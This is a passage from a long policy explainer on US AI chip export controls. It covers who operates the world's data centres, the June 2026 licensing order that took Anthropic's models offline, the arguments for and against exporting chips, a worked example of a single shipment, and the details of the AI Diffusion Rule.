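The host country would keep only part of this revenue. Much of it pays for imported chips, and if the operator is foreign, the profits leave too. The country keeps the taxes, the wages, and whatever the operator pays for land and electricity.

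The income also depends on US policy. Chinese companies have been major tenants in Southeast Asia, and Tom's Hardware cites reports of spare capacity there after the United States restricted such rentals in November 2026. Other tenants may take up that capacity, since compute is scarce worldwide. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year.

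### Who controls the chips

Countries are often classified by the chips on their territory. Gomes describes a scheme that Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins proposed in 2024 after checking where public cloud companies offer AI chips. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries have chips suited only to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries have none. Only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered GPUs.

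A country can be in the Compute North on this measure without controlling any of its chips, because the owner of the cloud region may be American. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, turned to industry databases where it found nothing clear, and checked each entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. For each project, they recorded the operator and used the investment value as a stand-in for compute.

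| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run fewer than one in five of the projects, but their projects tend to be large. The largest uncertainty is that 36% of the value has no known operator. US companies account for about 75% of the value whose operator is known, so the true American share could be well above 48%. It could also be lower, because public information about Chinese projects is scarce and the sample probably leaves many of them out.

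The operator matters because international law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad as well as activity on its own territory. Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Washington could also ask US operators to keep records of who trains what, or to refuse certain customers. Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States:

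0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 76%

So the US government may have legal power over about three-quarters of the world's compute, either because it is on US territory or because US companies operate it. But the 54% comes from a count of large cloud data centres, and the US share of AI chips is higher. The total is about 82% using the customs-based shares from the previous section, if US companies run 56% of the AI compute outside the US and China and none in China.

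A legal claim does not guarantee control. If the United States ordered a US company to cut off a customer in France and a French court ordered it to continue, the outcome would depend on which government the company feared more and on any treaty between the two countries. The host country also has a physical advantage because its police can enter the data centre.

Even a locally owned and operated data centre depends on whoever supplies its chips. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU information. An export ban doesn't switch off chips that are already running, so it has little effect at first. But more than half of the world's compute is less than a year old, so a host that can't buy new chips falls behind quickly.

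### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that firms and public bodies in allied countries got no warning, and that their contracts gave them no means of redress. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

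More chips wouldn't have helped these users. Customers of a closed model send it questions over a network and never receive its parameters, so even a country with plenty of idle H100s couldn't have run Anthropic's models on them. The episode shows that an order about a model can cut off a country's access to it, however many chips the country has. But the episode lasted less than three weeks and affected American customers too, so it isn't evidence that Washington would cut off an ally for long.

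A host country with chips could still run an open-weight model until the closed ones returned. That would have been a modest step down for ordinary office work, but it could have been a large one for cyber defence. In a test with 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, the most capable closed models achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code, on about 20 flaws, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 never did. K3 came out only in July, so a government looking for a substitute in June would have had to use something weaker.

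Some governments also won't want to run the strongest open-weight models in sensitive systems, because Chinese companies make them. Raschka calculated that in December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as the best Chinese open-weight model. Nobody can take back a model that a country has downloaded, but its developer can decide not to publish the next version.

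### Power, people and permission

A country needs around 110 megawatts of continuous power to run 100,000 H100-equivalents, based on OpenAI's figures, which work out at about 1.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads. Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Of the 775 projects, 12% had reported serious setbacks such as delays or cancellations. The usual causes were politics and regulation in the host country, or a lack of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. The rate was 30% in Malaysia and 25% in the Netherlands, where environmental rules repeatedly held up planning. The poorest countries didn't have the most setbacks, but they may attract few projects in the first place.

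Skilled people are harder to import than chips. China has stayed within months of the United States in AI with a fraction of the compute, but according to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. A Gulf state or a small European country with the same number of chips probably wouldn't get the same result. It could still make good use of them by adapting open models to its own language and laws, which takes fewer specialists than training a leading model from scratch.

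A host country needs the developer's permission to use the best closed models and, since June 2026, may also need the US government's. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee from the developer alone wouldn't be enough, because the Commerce Department issued an order in June that Anthropic had to obey.

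## What are the arguments for spreading US chips quickly, and for holding them back?

Few people in Washington want to sell American AI chips to everyone or to no one. One chapter of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) aims both to export American chips, models and software to every country willing to join a US-led alliance and to deny advanced compute to adversaries. The dispute is mostly about the countries and chips in between, and about what happens when the US refuses a sale. The buyer might wait or turn to the Chinese company Huawei, and the chip might go to an American company or to nobody. People who all want an American lead over China can disagree about policy because they expect different outcomes.

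### Do customers stay with the chips they start on?

Programmers mostly use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's programming platform, and the many tools others have built on it. Developers who switch to another company's chips have to rewrite or retune some of their code. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that more users attract more tools and trained engineers, which attract more users, until American technology is the world's default. On this view, the harm from a slow start could go far beyond the sales lost in the meantime.

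In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, made the lock-in argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. (Huang resigned that November, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.) He compared Nvidia's position to that of x86 and Arm, the processor designs in most laptops and phones, which competitors have found hard to displace. He was especially worried about open-weight models. If the best free models run best on Huawei's chips, he argued, buyers in the Middle East and the global south will choose those chips too.

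Patel objected that Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's chips. He added that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold well in China for years without stopping Chinese companies from dominating both markets. Huang answered that people can change cars easily, whereas moving a model to different chips takes a lot of work. CNAS (2025) is also sceptical of lock-in, because a chip is a one-off purchase and a developer using American hardware can later put domestic software on it.

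Both may be right, but about different customers. A leading developer has the engineers to move its models to other chips and buys enough chips to make the effort worthwhile, while a hospital group that downloads a finished model probably doesn't. Lock-in should therefore be weakest among the Chinese labs and strongest in countries with little AI industry of their own, so it is a better argument for selling to Brazil than to China.

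Even in Brazil, chip exports would only lock customers into US hardware. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that customers can train or run non-US models on US chips. More chip exports could therefore increase competition for American model developers.

### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

The White House plan says failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that would push countries towards America's rivals. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, wanted American companies to have the largest possible share of the world market, according to TechSpot's *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind*. He supported sales to allied countries that accept US security requirements.

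Sacks also applied part of this argument to China. *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he opposed selling China the latest chips but wanted to use older ones to take market share from Huawei. His colleague Sriram Krishnan explained in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that such sales cut Huawei's revenue and so slow its technical progress. In November 2026, President Trump was still defending sales of less advanced chips.

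The usual precedent is 5G mobile networks. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says that the United States pioneered the underlying technology but let Huawei build much of the world's equipment, then spent years and billions of dollars trying to reverse this.

But Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to sell, and it doesn't have many AI chips to spare. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts China's AI chip production at 1 to 4% of the US level in 2025 and expects 1 to 2% in 2026. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped millions of chips in its best year ever. Even if he is right, Chinese companies are short of compute, so each chip Huawei exports is one they don't get. For now, most buyers who are refused US chips would probably wait, pay more or rent.

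This could change as Chinese production grows. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that export controls speed that growth by giving Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips. The effect is plausible but hard to measure. ITIF itself quotes an estimate that China has invested the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, America's big chip subsidy law, in almost every year since 2014, which was eight years before the first controls on AI chips.

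### Who earns the money for research?

Chip sales also pay for the next generation of chips. ITIF argues that sudden rule changes punish American firms that had designed products to comply with the old rules, and weaken them against foreign competitors. Nvidia objected more broadly to the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, saying that the government had been wise to leave the design and sale of mainstream computers to the market for decades, and that this had driven innovation. The White House also argues that revenue helps chip companies advance, but Axios notes that by this reasoning, the government slows American companies when it demands a cut of their sales to China.

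During a shortage, though, a chip company loses little from a refused sale. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, for which it had firm orders from OpenAI, Google and others, according to CNAS. Huang expected Nvidia to sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip families through 2027 and still fall short of demand.

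Companies that use the chips also fund research. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a loop in which more chips make better AI products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. So a chip that goes to an American AI developer instead of a foreign buyer also supports American research, but at the developer rather than the chipmaker. Huang complained to Patel about this trade-off, asking why chipmakers should lose a whole market so that model developers could benefit.

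### Power and capital abroad

Partner countries also have electricity and building sites that American companies need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will probably need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The US grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of total capacity, and by one estimate it gained only about 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. In northern Virginia, a new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Legislators in several states have introduced bills to block new sites.

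In a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, a US site would be worth about $10 billion over its life, and a year's delay in connecting it to power would cost about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $440 million. A country that can supply power a year sooner therefore offers more than one with cheap power. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest, with projects taking about 24 and 22 months from approval to first operation. With a year's delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

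Foreign capital would help too, since the build-out will cost trillions of dollars over a decade. Norway's state pension fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

Fewer countries make these offers than the general argument implies. Germany was the slowest of the ten, and Dutch projects can wait up to ten years for a grid connection. The Gulf states are quick but small. Together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, while 100 gigawatts running all year would use 876. They also face military risks. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Many American developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, though large turbines now take two to three years to arrive.

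### What a lead in compute protects

The main argument for restraint is that whoever has more compute gets dangerous capabilities first and can use them on a larger scale. When Patel interviewed Huang, Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was holding back because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Patel argued that because an American company built such a model first, other American companies had time to repair their software before an adversary had a similar one. Compute also limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run, and a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

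The concern extends to ordinary commercial systems. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* argues that AI able to optimise a company's supply chain can also coordinate military logistics.

Huang replied that Mythos had needed only a modest amount of compute, and that China already has plenty. He said China has so much cheap energy that it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He thought that talks between American and Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for would make the world safer than cutting China off. Patel answered that his own argument didn't depend on a threshold, because any additional compute helps.

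The evidence on compute and capability mostly supports Patel here. IFP estimates that each doubling of the US compute advantage is worth about three months of lead. But this also means that restraint gains months at best, and those months help only if someone uses them, for example to repair software. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even leading supporters of export controls tend to accept that China will develop frontier models, and hope instead to deny it the economy-wide benefits.

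This argument applies only indirectly to most third countries. A chip in Brazil, for example, adds to China's compute only if a Chinese company can obtain or rent it.

### After the chip arrives

Smugglers can move a chip to China, a data centre can rent it to a Chinese company, or the host government can seize it. Different safeguards work against each.

The White House plan recommends location verification to counter smuggling. In one version, the chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. CNAS supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require such checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. But location checks can't detect rental to a Chinese company, because the company can use the chip without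 moving it.

AI Frontiers suggests that other countries rent chips in US data centres instead. This would solve the smuggling and seizure problems and keep the operator under US law. However, some countries require certain data to stay within their borders, and customers who remember that Anthropic suddenly withdrew its models in June 2026 may not want to depend on a US site.

Seizure is less likely, but hosting gives a government leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare it to that of oil exporters. They say a country or bloc with even a few per cent of the world's compute could do real damage by threatening to take it offline. They use this to argue that democracies should build more, but it applies equally to Gulf monarchies that host American data centres. The threat would weaken with time, since the host would get no new chips.

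Buyers need new chips every year, so the United States can keep asking for something in return, such as better security or limits on Chinese tenants. CNAS argues that the chip shortage increases this leverage.

People who favour faster exports also want to use access to win influence, but by granting it generously. President Trump's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025) presents worldwide adoption of American AI as a way to strengthen ties with allies. But a country that already has its chips has less reason to make concessions. Withholding chips to win concessions also has a weakness, since a country is less likely to make them if it expects Washington to change the rules again.

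### Fewer sites to watch

Restraint could also make AI easier to monitor. Ball notes that anyone can copy a model, whereas compute is a physical good that officials can find and count. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses so much power that it is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. If most large sites were in a few countries, with known owners, governments could track who was training very large models. A future international agreement to limit or pause such training would be easier to verify with fifty known sites than with five hundred.

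Monitoring large sites wouldn't catch everything. A state can run a copy of Kimi K3 on five servers, which no satellite will find. Ball adds that developers can increasingly train modest models on computers spread across many sites. He also warns that a device built into chips to inspect their computations would be a security hole at the very least, and that more American surveillance would encourage other countries to develop chips without it.

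It's also unclear whether holding chips back would help monitoring overall. An American chip in a US-owned data centre in Malaysia is easier to monitor than the Huawei chip that might replace it. And if nearly all the compute were in the United States, other parties to an agreement would have to trust American inspectors or send their own. Monitoring requires large sites with known operators, which can exist in many countries.

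### When an exported chip is one that a US company doesn't get

The shortage of chips has strengthened the case for holding them back. In 2024 and 2025, companies building AI data centres most often ran short of power. By 2026, chip supply was becoming the tightest limit, according to CNAS. TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. Its most advanced production lines for AI chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year. They sometimes ran above 100%, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance.

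Memory is scarce too. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Each gigabyte of it takes three to four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

Higher prices don't produce more chips quickly, because a new factory takes two to four years to build. The supply in 2026 therefore depends mainly on decisions made several years earlier. TSMC and the large memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. The memory makers were losing money, and chip companies remembered overbuilding after the pandemic. One sign of the shortage is that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years before, although old chips normally get cheaper. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up in 2027. The head of SK Hynix, a memory maker, thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

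CNAS argues that while supply is fixed, every chip that goes to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), sets out three conditions for this to be true. Making a new chip for export reduces the supply for US buyers if it uses the same inputs as their chips, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and US buyers would otherwise have got that input. IFP judged that new H200s for China very probably met all three conditions in 2026. Making an older chip design for export can even reduce US compute by more than the buyer gains, because the same memory could have gone into a newer chip.

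Exporting a chip that is already in stock deprives US buyers only if one of them would have bought it at the price the foreign customer is paying. In late 2025 Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock while American customers queued for newer models. IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting this stock at current prices would leave US buyers short.

The logic also fails when an American company owns the data centre abroad. CNAS says that most exported chips go to such data centres, and that American AI companies already count these sites when they complain of a shortage. If Amazon installs a chip in Malaysia instead of Virginia, Amazon can still use it for research or to serve customers.

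Refusing an export also doesn't help American buyers if they have nowhere to plug in the chip. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said his company's biggest problem was power, not a glut of compute. But OpenAI reported in early 2026 that its limit had moved from power to chips. So the tighter limit can differ between companies in the same year, and policy can change it. CNAS warns that if Washington restricted exports to allies, American companies would lose data centre capacity in those countries, and power could become the main limit again.

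CNAS therefore supports large exports to allies while opposing sales to China. Its reasoning works well for US-owned sites but less well for chips that foreign companies buy for themselves. During a shortage, selling a chip to a French company leaves one fewer for American companies, just as selling it to a Chinese company would. The sale to the French company therefore has to be justified by the value of the alliance and the market, not by American access to compute.

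### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, propose a middle position. They don't want the world's AI build-out to go faster overall. They want more of it to happen in democracies. The United States would lead a loose network of partners, without a formal organisation, and give its members preferential access to chips in return for common standards on matters such as data centre security. They describe this as a more durable version of the AI Diffusion Rule, perhaps negotiated with allies instead of imposed on them. (Phillips-Robins advised the Commerce Secretary in the administration that wrote that rule.)

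The proposal would relieve the American power shortage without relying mainly on the Gulf. The United States, India and major US allies together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. The coalition would also include Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so it could coordinate on more than chips.

Its main difficulty is that many of the democracies build slowly. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its large AI data centres in June 2025, and a year later nobody had started construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits and better-managed grid queues, but if American companies had to wait for these reforms, most of the chips would go to the United States or the Gulf in the meantime.

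Whether a country is a democracy is also an imperfect guide to the risk that chips will be diverted. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, but The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS put both on its list of countries with higher-than-normal risk.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* takes a middle position, proposing to judge sales by their effect on the ratio of US to Chinese compute, which it estimates to be at least nine to one. Limiting chip quality alone doesn't protect that ratio, because China can still narrow it by buying enough older chips.

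### Does each control force a wider one?

Any middle position would restrict some chip sales and allow others, and Ball argues that such restrictions keep expanding. The Biden administration began in 2022 with strict controls on a few products for China, a policy it called "small yard, high fence". The controls made the chips more valuable in China, so people smuggled them or found legal ways around the rules. Officials responded with more rules, and within about two years they were proposing to regulate large data centres and advanced models worldwide. Ball was writing in 2025, but the pattern continued in November 2026, when BIS extended the controls to renting and called this "a logical extension of existing controls".

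The rule also stretches BIS's legal authority. According to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend that authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. It then issued the rule anyway.

A gap in a control doesn't show that the control was a mistake. The government can close the gap or accept the leak, and BIS (2026) presents the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. The government has also loosened its policy by dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, easing the terms for the Emirates and beginning to consider some sales to China. Ball thinks the controls have worked reasonably well and that their benefits may have outweighed the harms. His objection is most useful as a warning that officials who propose a narrow control should also consider the wider ones that will probably follow, and the staff needed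 to enforce them. He says Congress has never given BIS enough money even for its existing controls.

### One shipment, three assumptions

A simple example shows how much these arguments depend on the facts. It is the author's own illustration, with assumed numbers, not a forecast. A company in a third country wants to buy 100,000 H100-equivalents for its own data centre, and the US government has to decide whether to allow it. Assume that:

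- if Washington refuses, Huawei supplies 20% of the order and the company goes without the rest;
- if Washington agrees, Chinese companies end up using 10% of the chips, through smuggling or rental;
- if Washington agrees, US buyers get 75,000 fewer H100-equivalents, because supply is fixed and about three-quarters of new compute goes to the United States.

Counting every H100-equivalent the same, the effect of saying yes is:

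Huawei sales prevented − leak − US buyers' loss = 20,000 − 10,000 − 75,000 = −65,000

The United States would do better to refuse. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Result of saying yes |
|---|---|
| None | −65,000 |
| Huawei would supply nothing | −85,000 |
| Huawei would supply 60% | −25,000 |
| Nothing leaks | −55,000 |
| 49% leaks | −104,000 |
| US buyers lose nothing | +10,000 |

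Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centres in November 2026 to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. At the extreme, a single site could therefore get 49% of its business from Chinese companies.

Only the loss to US buyers changes the answer. With the other assumptions unchanged, saying yes is better if US buyers lose less than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which might happen if the chips came from unwanted stock or if American sites had no power for them. Huawei's share, which gets much of the attention in the political debate, would have to exceed 85% to have the same effect. Someone who believes strongly in lock-in could object that each chip Huawei sells brings it more sales later and so should count for more. To change the answer, it would have to count for over four times as much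 as a chip that a US buyer loses.

Counting every chip the same also understates the damage from leaks. If the US lead depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and that ratio is nine to one, each H100-equivalent a Chinese company gains does as much harm as nine lost by American companies. The 10% leak is then equivalent to losing 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than US buyers lose. Even if US buyers lost nothing, approval would be worthwhile only if the leak were below about 2%. An American cloud company that checks its tenants carefully might achieve that, but a local operator that depends on Chinese customers would not.

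The sum leaves out the buyer's gain. Even allowing for the leak, the buyer's country would have at least 70,000 more H100-equivalents for its own use if the sale is approved than if it is refused. If the country is a close ally, Washington may value that compute almost as much as its own. The answer would then change again, because 70,000 is slightly more than the 65,000 that the United States loses in the first calculation.

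## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and why was it dropped?

Officials normally judge large chip orders like the one in that example case by case. In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, BIS tried to settle most such cases in advance with a formula. Its AI Diffusion Rule allowed most countries a fixed amount of compute, with separate, larger allowances for companies that met American security standards. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before then, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

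The rule was meant to do more than keep chips away from China. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could aid hacking and mass surveillance, but could also do a great deal of good in the hands of vetted companies under secure conditions. BIS therefore wanted some control over where the largest clusters were located and who ran them. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, one aim was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

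### Who needed a licence

The BIS (2025) regulation requires a licence by default for advanced AI chips sent anywhere in the world, but treats three groups of countries differently.

- **Eighteen allies** could import chips under a licence exception, without a limit on quantity. They were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
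- **Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo**, such as China and Russia, faced a presumption that BIS would refuse.
- **Every other country** had a cap. BIS would presume approval until the country reached it, and refuse after that.

Eligibility for the allies' exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was building. A German company could use the exception for a site in Germany, but an Indian company building there could not.

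The capped group included some close American partners. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide for companies in this group, lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies, so the other 17 had caps. For the Emirates, the cap added to an existing licence requirement. Poland and India lost more, because both were in group A:5 and companies there could previously buy AI chips without a licence.

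### The cap in chips

Each capped country could receive 790 million TPP under licence from 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The cap was a total for all three years. Chips that arrived before 2025 didn't count towards it. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100%, to about 99,800 H100s, by giving the United States assurances. BIS set no figures for the years after 2027 and planned to review the caps annually.

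The cap was the same for every country in the group, from Malta, with about half a million people, to India, with more than 1.4 billion. It also didn't grow with the industry. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the cap of 49,900 would have been 0.25% of the total. If the total then grew 2.5-fold a year, the cap would be 0.04% of it by the end of 2027.

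Small orders did not count towards the cap. BIS counted only licensed chips, and a company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A university or hospital would rarely have needed more. The allowance applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase it by ordering through subsidiaries.

Another exception covered companies that make or store AI chips and servers before sending them on to customers. Without it, a server factory in Mexico could have used up Mexico's cap by building machines bound for the United States.

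### Approved operators

The cap per country was much less of a limit than it looks, because BIS offered data centre operators two kinds of approval. Chips sent to approved operators would not have counted against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a universal operator. With one approval, it could build data centres anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power, measured in TPP, in the United States and the 18 allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator that wanted to put the full remaining 25% elsewhere therefore had to spread it over at least four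 other countries.

These percentages would have allowed large operators to place many chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers together owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had become universal operators, they could together have put 3.5 million in capped countries, with up to 980,000 in a single country, nearly 20 times that country's own cap. The allowance would have risen as the companies bought more chips. The 25% limit probably wouldn't have constrained them much as a group, because only about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and some of that is in the 18 allies. The 7% limit could have restricted a company that wanted one very large site in the Gulf or Malaysia.

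Companies from capped countries could apply to become national operators. Mondaq (2025) describes this as permission to build in specified places up to a specified scale. Each approval covered one company in one country and came with a rising limit:

| Period | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
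| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The limits match round numbers of H100s so closely that BIS probably chose the chip counts first and converted them into the limits. The limits would have risen eightfold in two years, slightly faster than the world total was growing. By 2027, one approved company could therefore have had more than six times as much compute as the ordinary cap allowed for its whole country, and several companies in a country could each have had their own allowance.

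### A company that wants 100,000 H100s

Suppose that a Polish cloud company wants 100,000 H100s for a data centre in Poland, which comes to about 1.58 billion TPP. It would have had these options:

| Route | Most it could get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for the 18 allies | None | Poland isn't one of them |
| Small-order exception | 1,700 a year | It would take 59 years |
| Ordinary licence | 49,900 by the end of 2027 | It would need Poland's whole cap |
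| Ordinary licence, with the cap doubled | 99,800 by the end of 2027 | It would need the whole cap and an agreement between governments |
| Approval as a national operator | 100,000 by the end of 2025, 320,000 in 2027 | It would have to meet the security and ownership conditions |
| Renting from a universal operator | 7% of that operator's compute | The operator would need at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents |

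Approval as a national operator is the only realistic way for the company to own that many chips. It could instead rent them in Poland from an American hyperscaler, which would own the data centre. The average hyperscaler had enough to supply them, with about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the Polish company did neither, it would have to compete with every other Polish importer for space under the ordinary cap. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned that the rule had started a race for that space.

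To be approved as a national operator, a company had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, show that it didn't depend on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment, and have no ties to certain military or intelligence bodies. It also had to show that it could verify its chips' location, for example by timing signals. Every year, an outside assessor would have to certify that its security met the US government's standard for cloud services that hold highly sensitive data. Its core server areas could not have windows. A company from a capped country also needed its government to have an arrangement with Washington.

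Approval also came with limits on how the company could use the chips. Universal and national operators needed separate permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and the 18 allies. The threshold started at 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times what GPT-3 took, and would rise as better open-weight models came out. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The Polish company could still have run models for customers, trained open-weight models, or fine-tuned an advanced closed model using up to a quarter as many operations as its original training.

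The rule also required a licence to send the parameters of such closed models abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. Without this requirement, a restricted buyer could have obtained a finished model without needing the chips to train one.

The rule would therefore have done more to determine who built data centres than to limit how much they built. American hyperscalers could have kept expanding in most capped countries, while local companies would have needed US government approval to grow beyond a modest size.

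### The objections and the replies

Nvidia objected that the government should leave the sale of mainstream computers to the market, a position that also suited its commercial interests. Nvidia sells to cloud companies of every size. The rule would have steered foreign demand towards the hyperscalers, some of which, such as Google and Amazon, design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

One reply to the sales argument was that the rule redirected chip sales without really limiting them. Hughes Hubbard & Reed reported speculation in January 2025 that the new administration might welcome the rule for this reason. The chip shortage later made this reply more convincing. But redirecting sales doesn't help a country under a cap, and Nvidia might reasonably prefer many customers to a few very powerful ones.

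Foreign governments objected to their place in the ranking. The European Commission responded in January 2025 that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also divided the EU's single market, because a cloud company could bring chips into Germany freely but might need a licence to move them to Poland. The Trump administration adopted the objection to the ranking when it dropped the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the downgrading of dozens of countries to "second-tier status" as a reason.

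Defenders could reply that the ranking was negotiable, since a government could double its cap and its companies could apply for approval. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Lennart Heim of RAND describes the rule as an attempt to build a US-led AI ecosystem, using America's strength in chips to get other countries to accept its security standards. For that to work, access has to be conditional. But BIS published no test for joining the 18 allies, so a government could offer assurances and still not know whether its cap would ever be lifted. A country like Poland, already an American military ally, had good reason to find this insulting.

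The critics were partly right about the paperwork. The rule fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, and approved operators would have had to report on their chips twice a year and keep records for five years. But the burden would have depended on the type of buyer. A universal operator would have needed one approval, which BIS meant to decide within 30 days, and would then have had to give 180 days' notice of each new site. That might have been easier than applying for separate licences in every country that already required them. A first-time national operator would have had far more to do, while the smallest buyers would mainly have had to sign a certificate.

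Technology companies also warned that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*, which describes months of lobbying by chip designers and cloud platforms. Huawei had too few chips to supply many of these customers in 2025 or 2026, but a country planning ten years ahead might still have wanted a second supplier after the US limited its exports. The rule's conditions for approved operators, however, discouraged the use of Chinese suppliers. Hughes Hubbard & Reed thought BIS had designed them to make companies choose between American and Chinese equipment, and many applicants would have had to give up Chinese ties to qualify.

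The administration that dropped the rule took Huawei seriously too. On the day the decision was announced, O'Melveny recounts, BIS issued guidance warning that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere could break US export controls. Dropping the rule removed one possible reason for buying Huawei's chips, and the guidance threatened buyers with penalties.

### Eighteen months on the books

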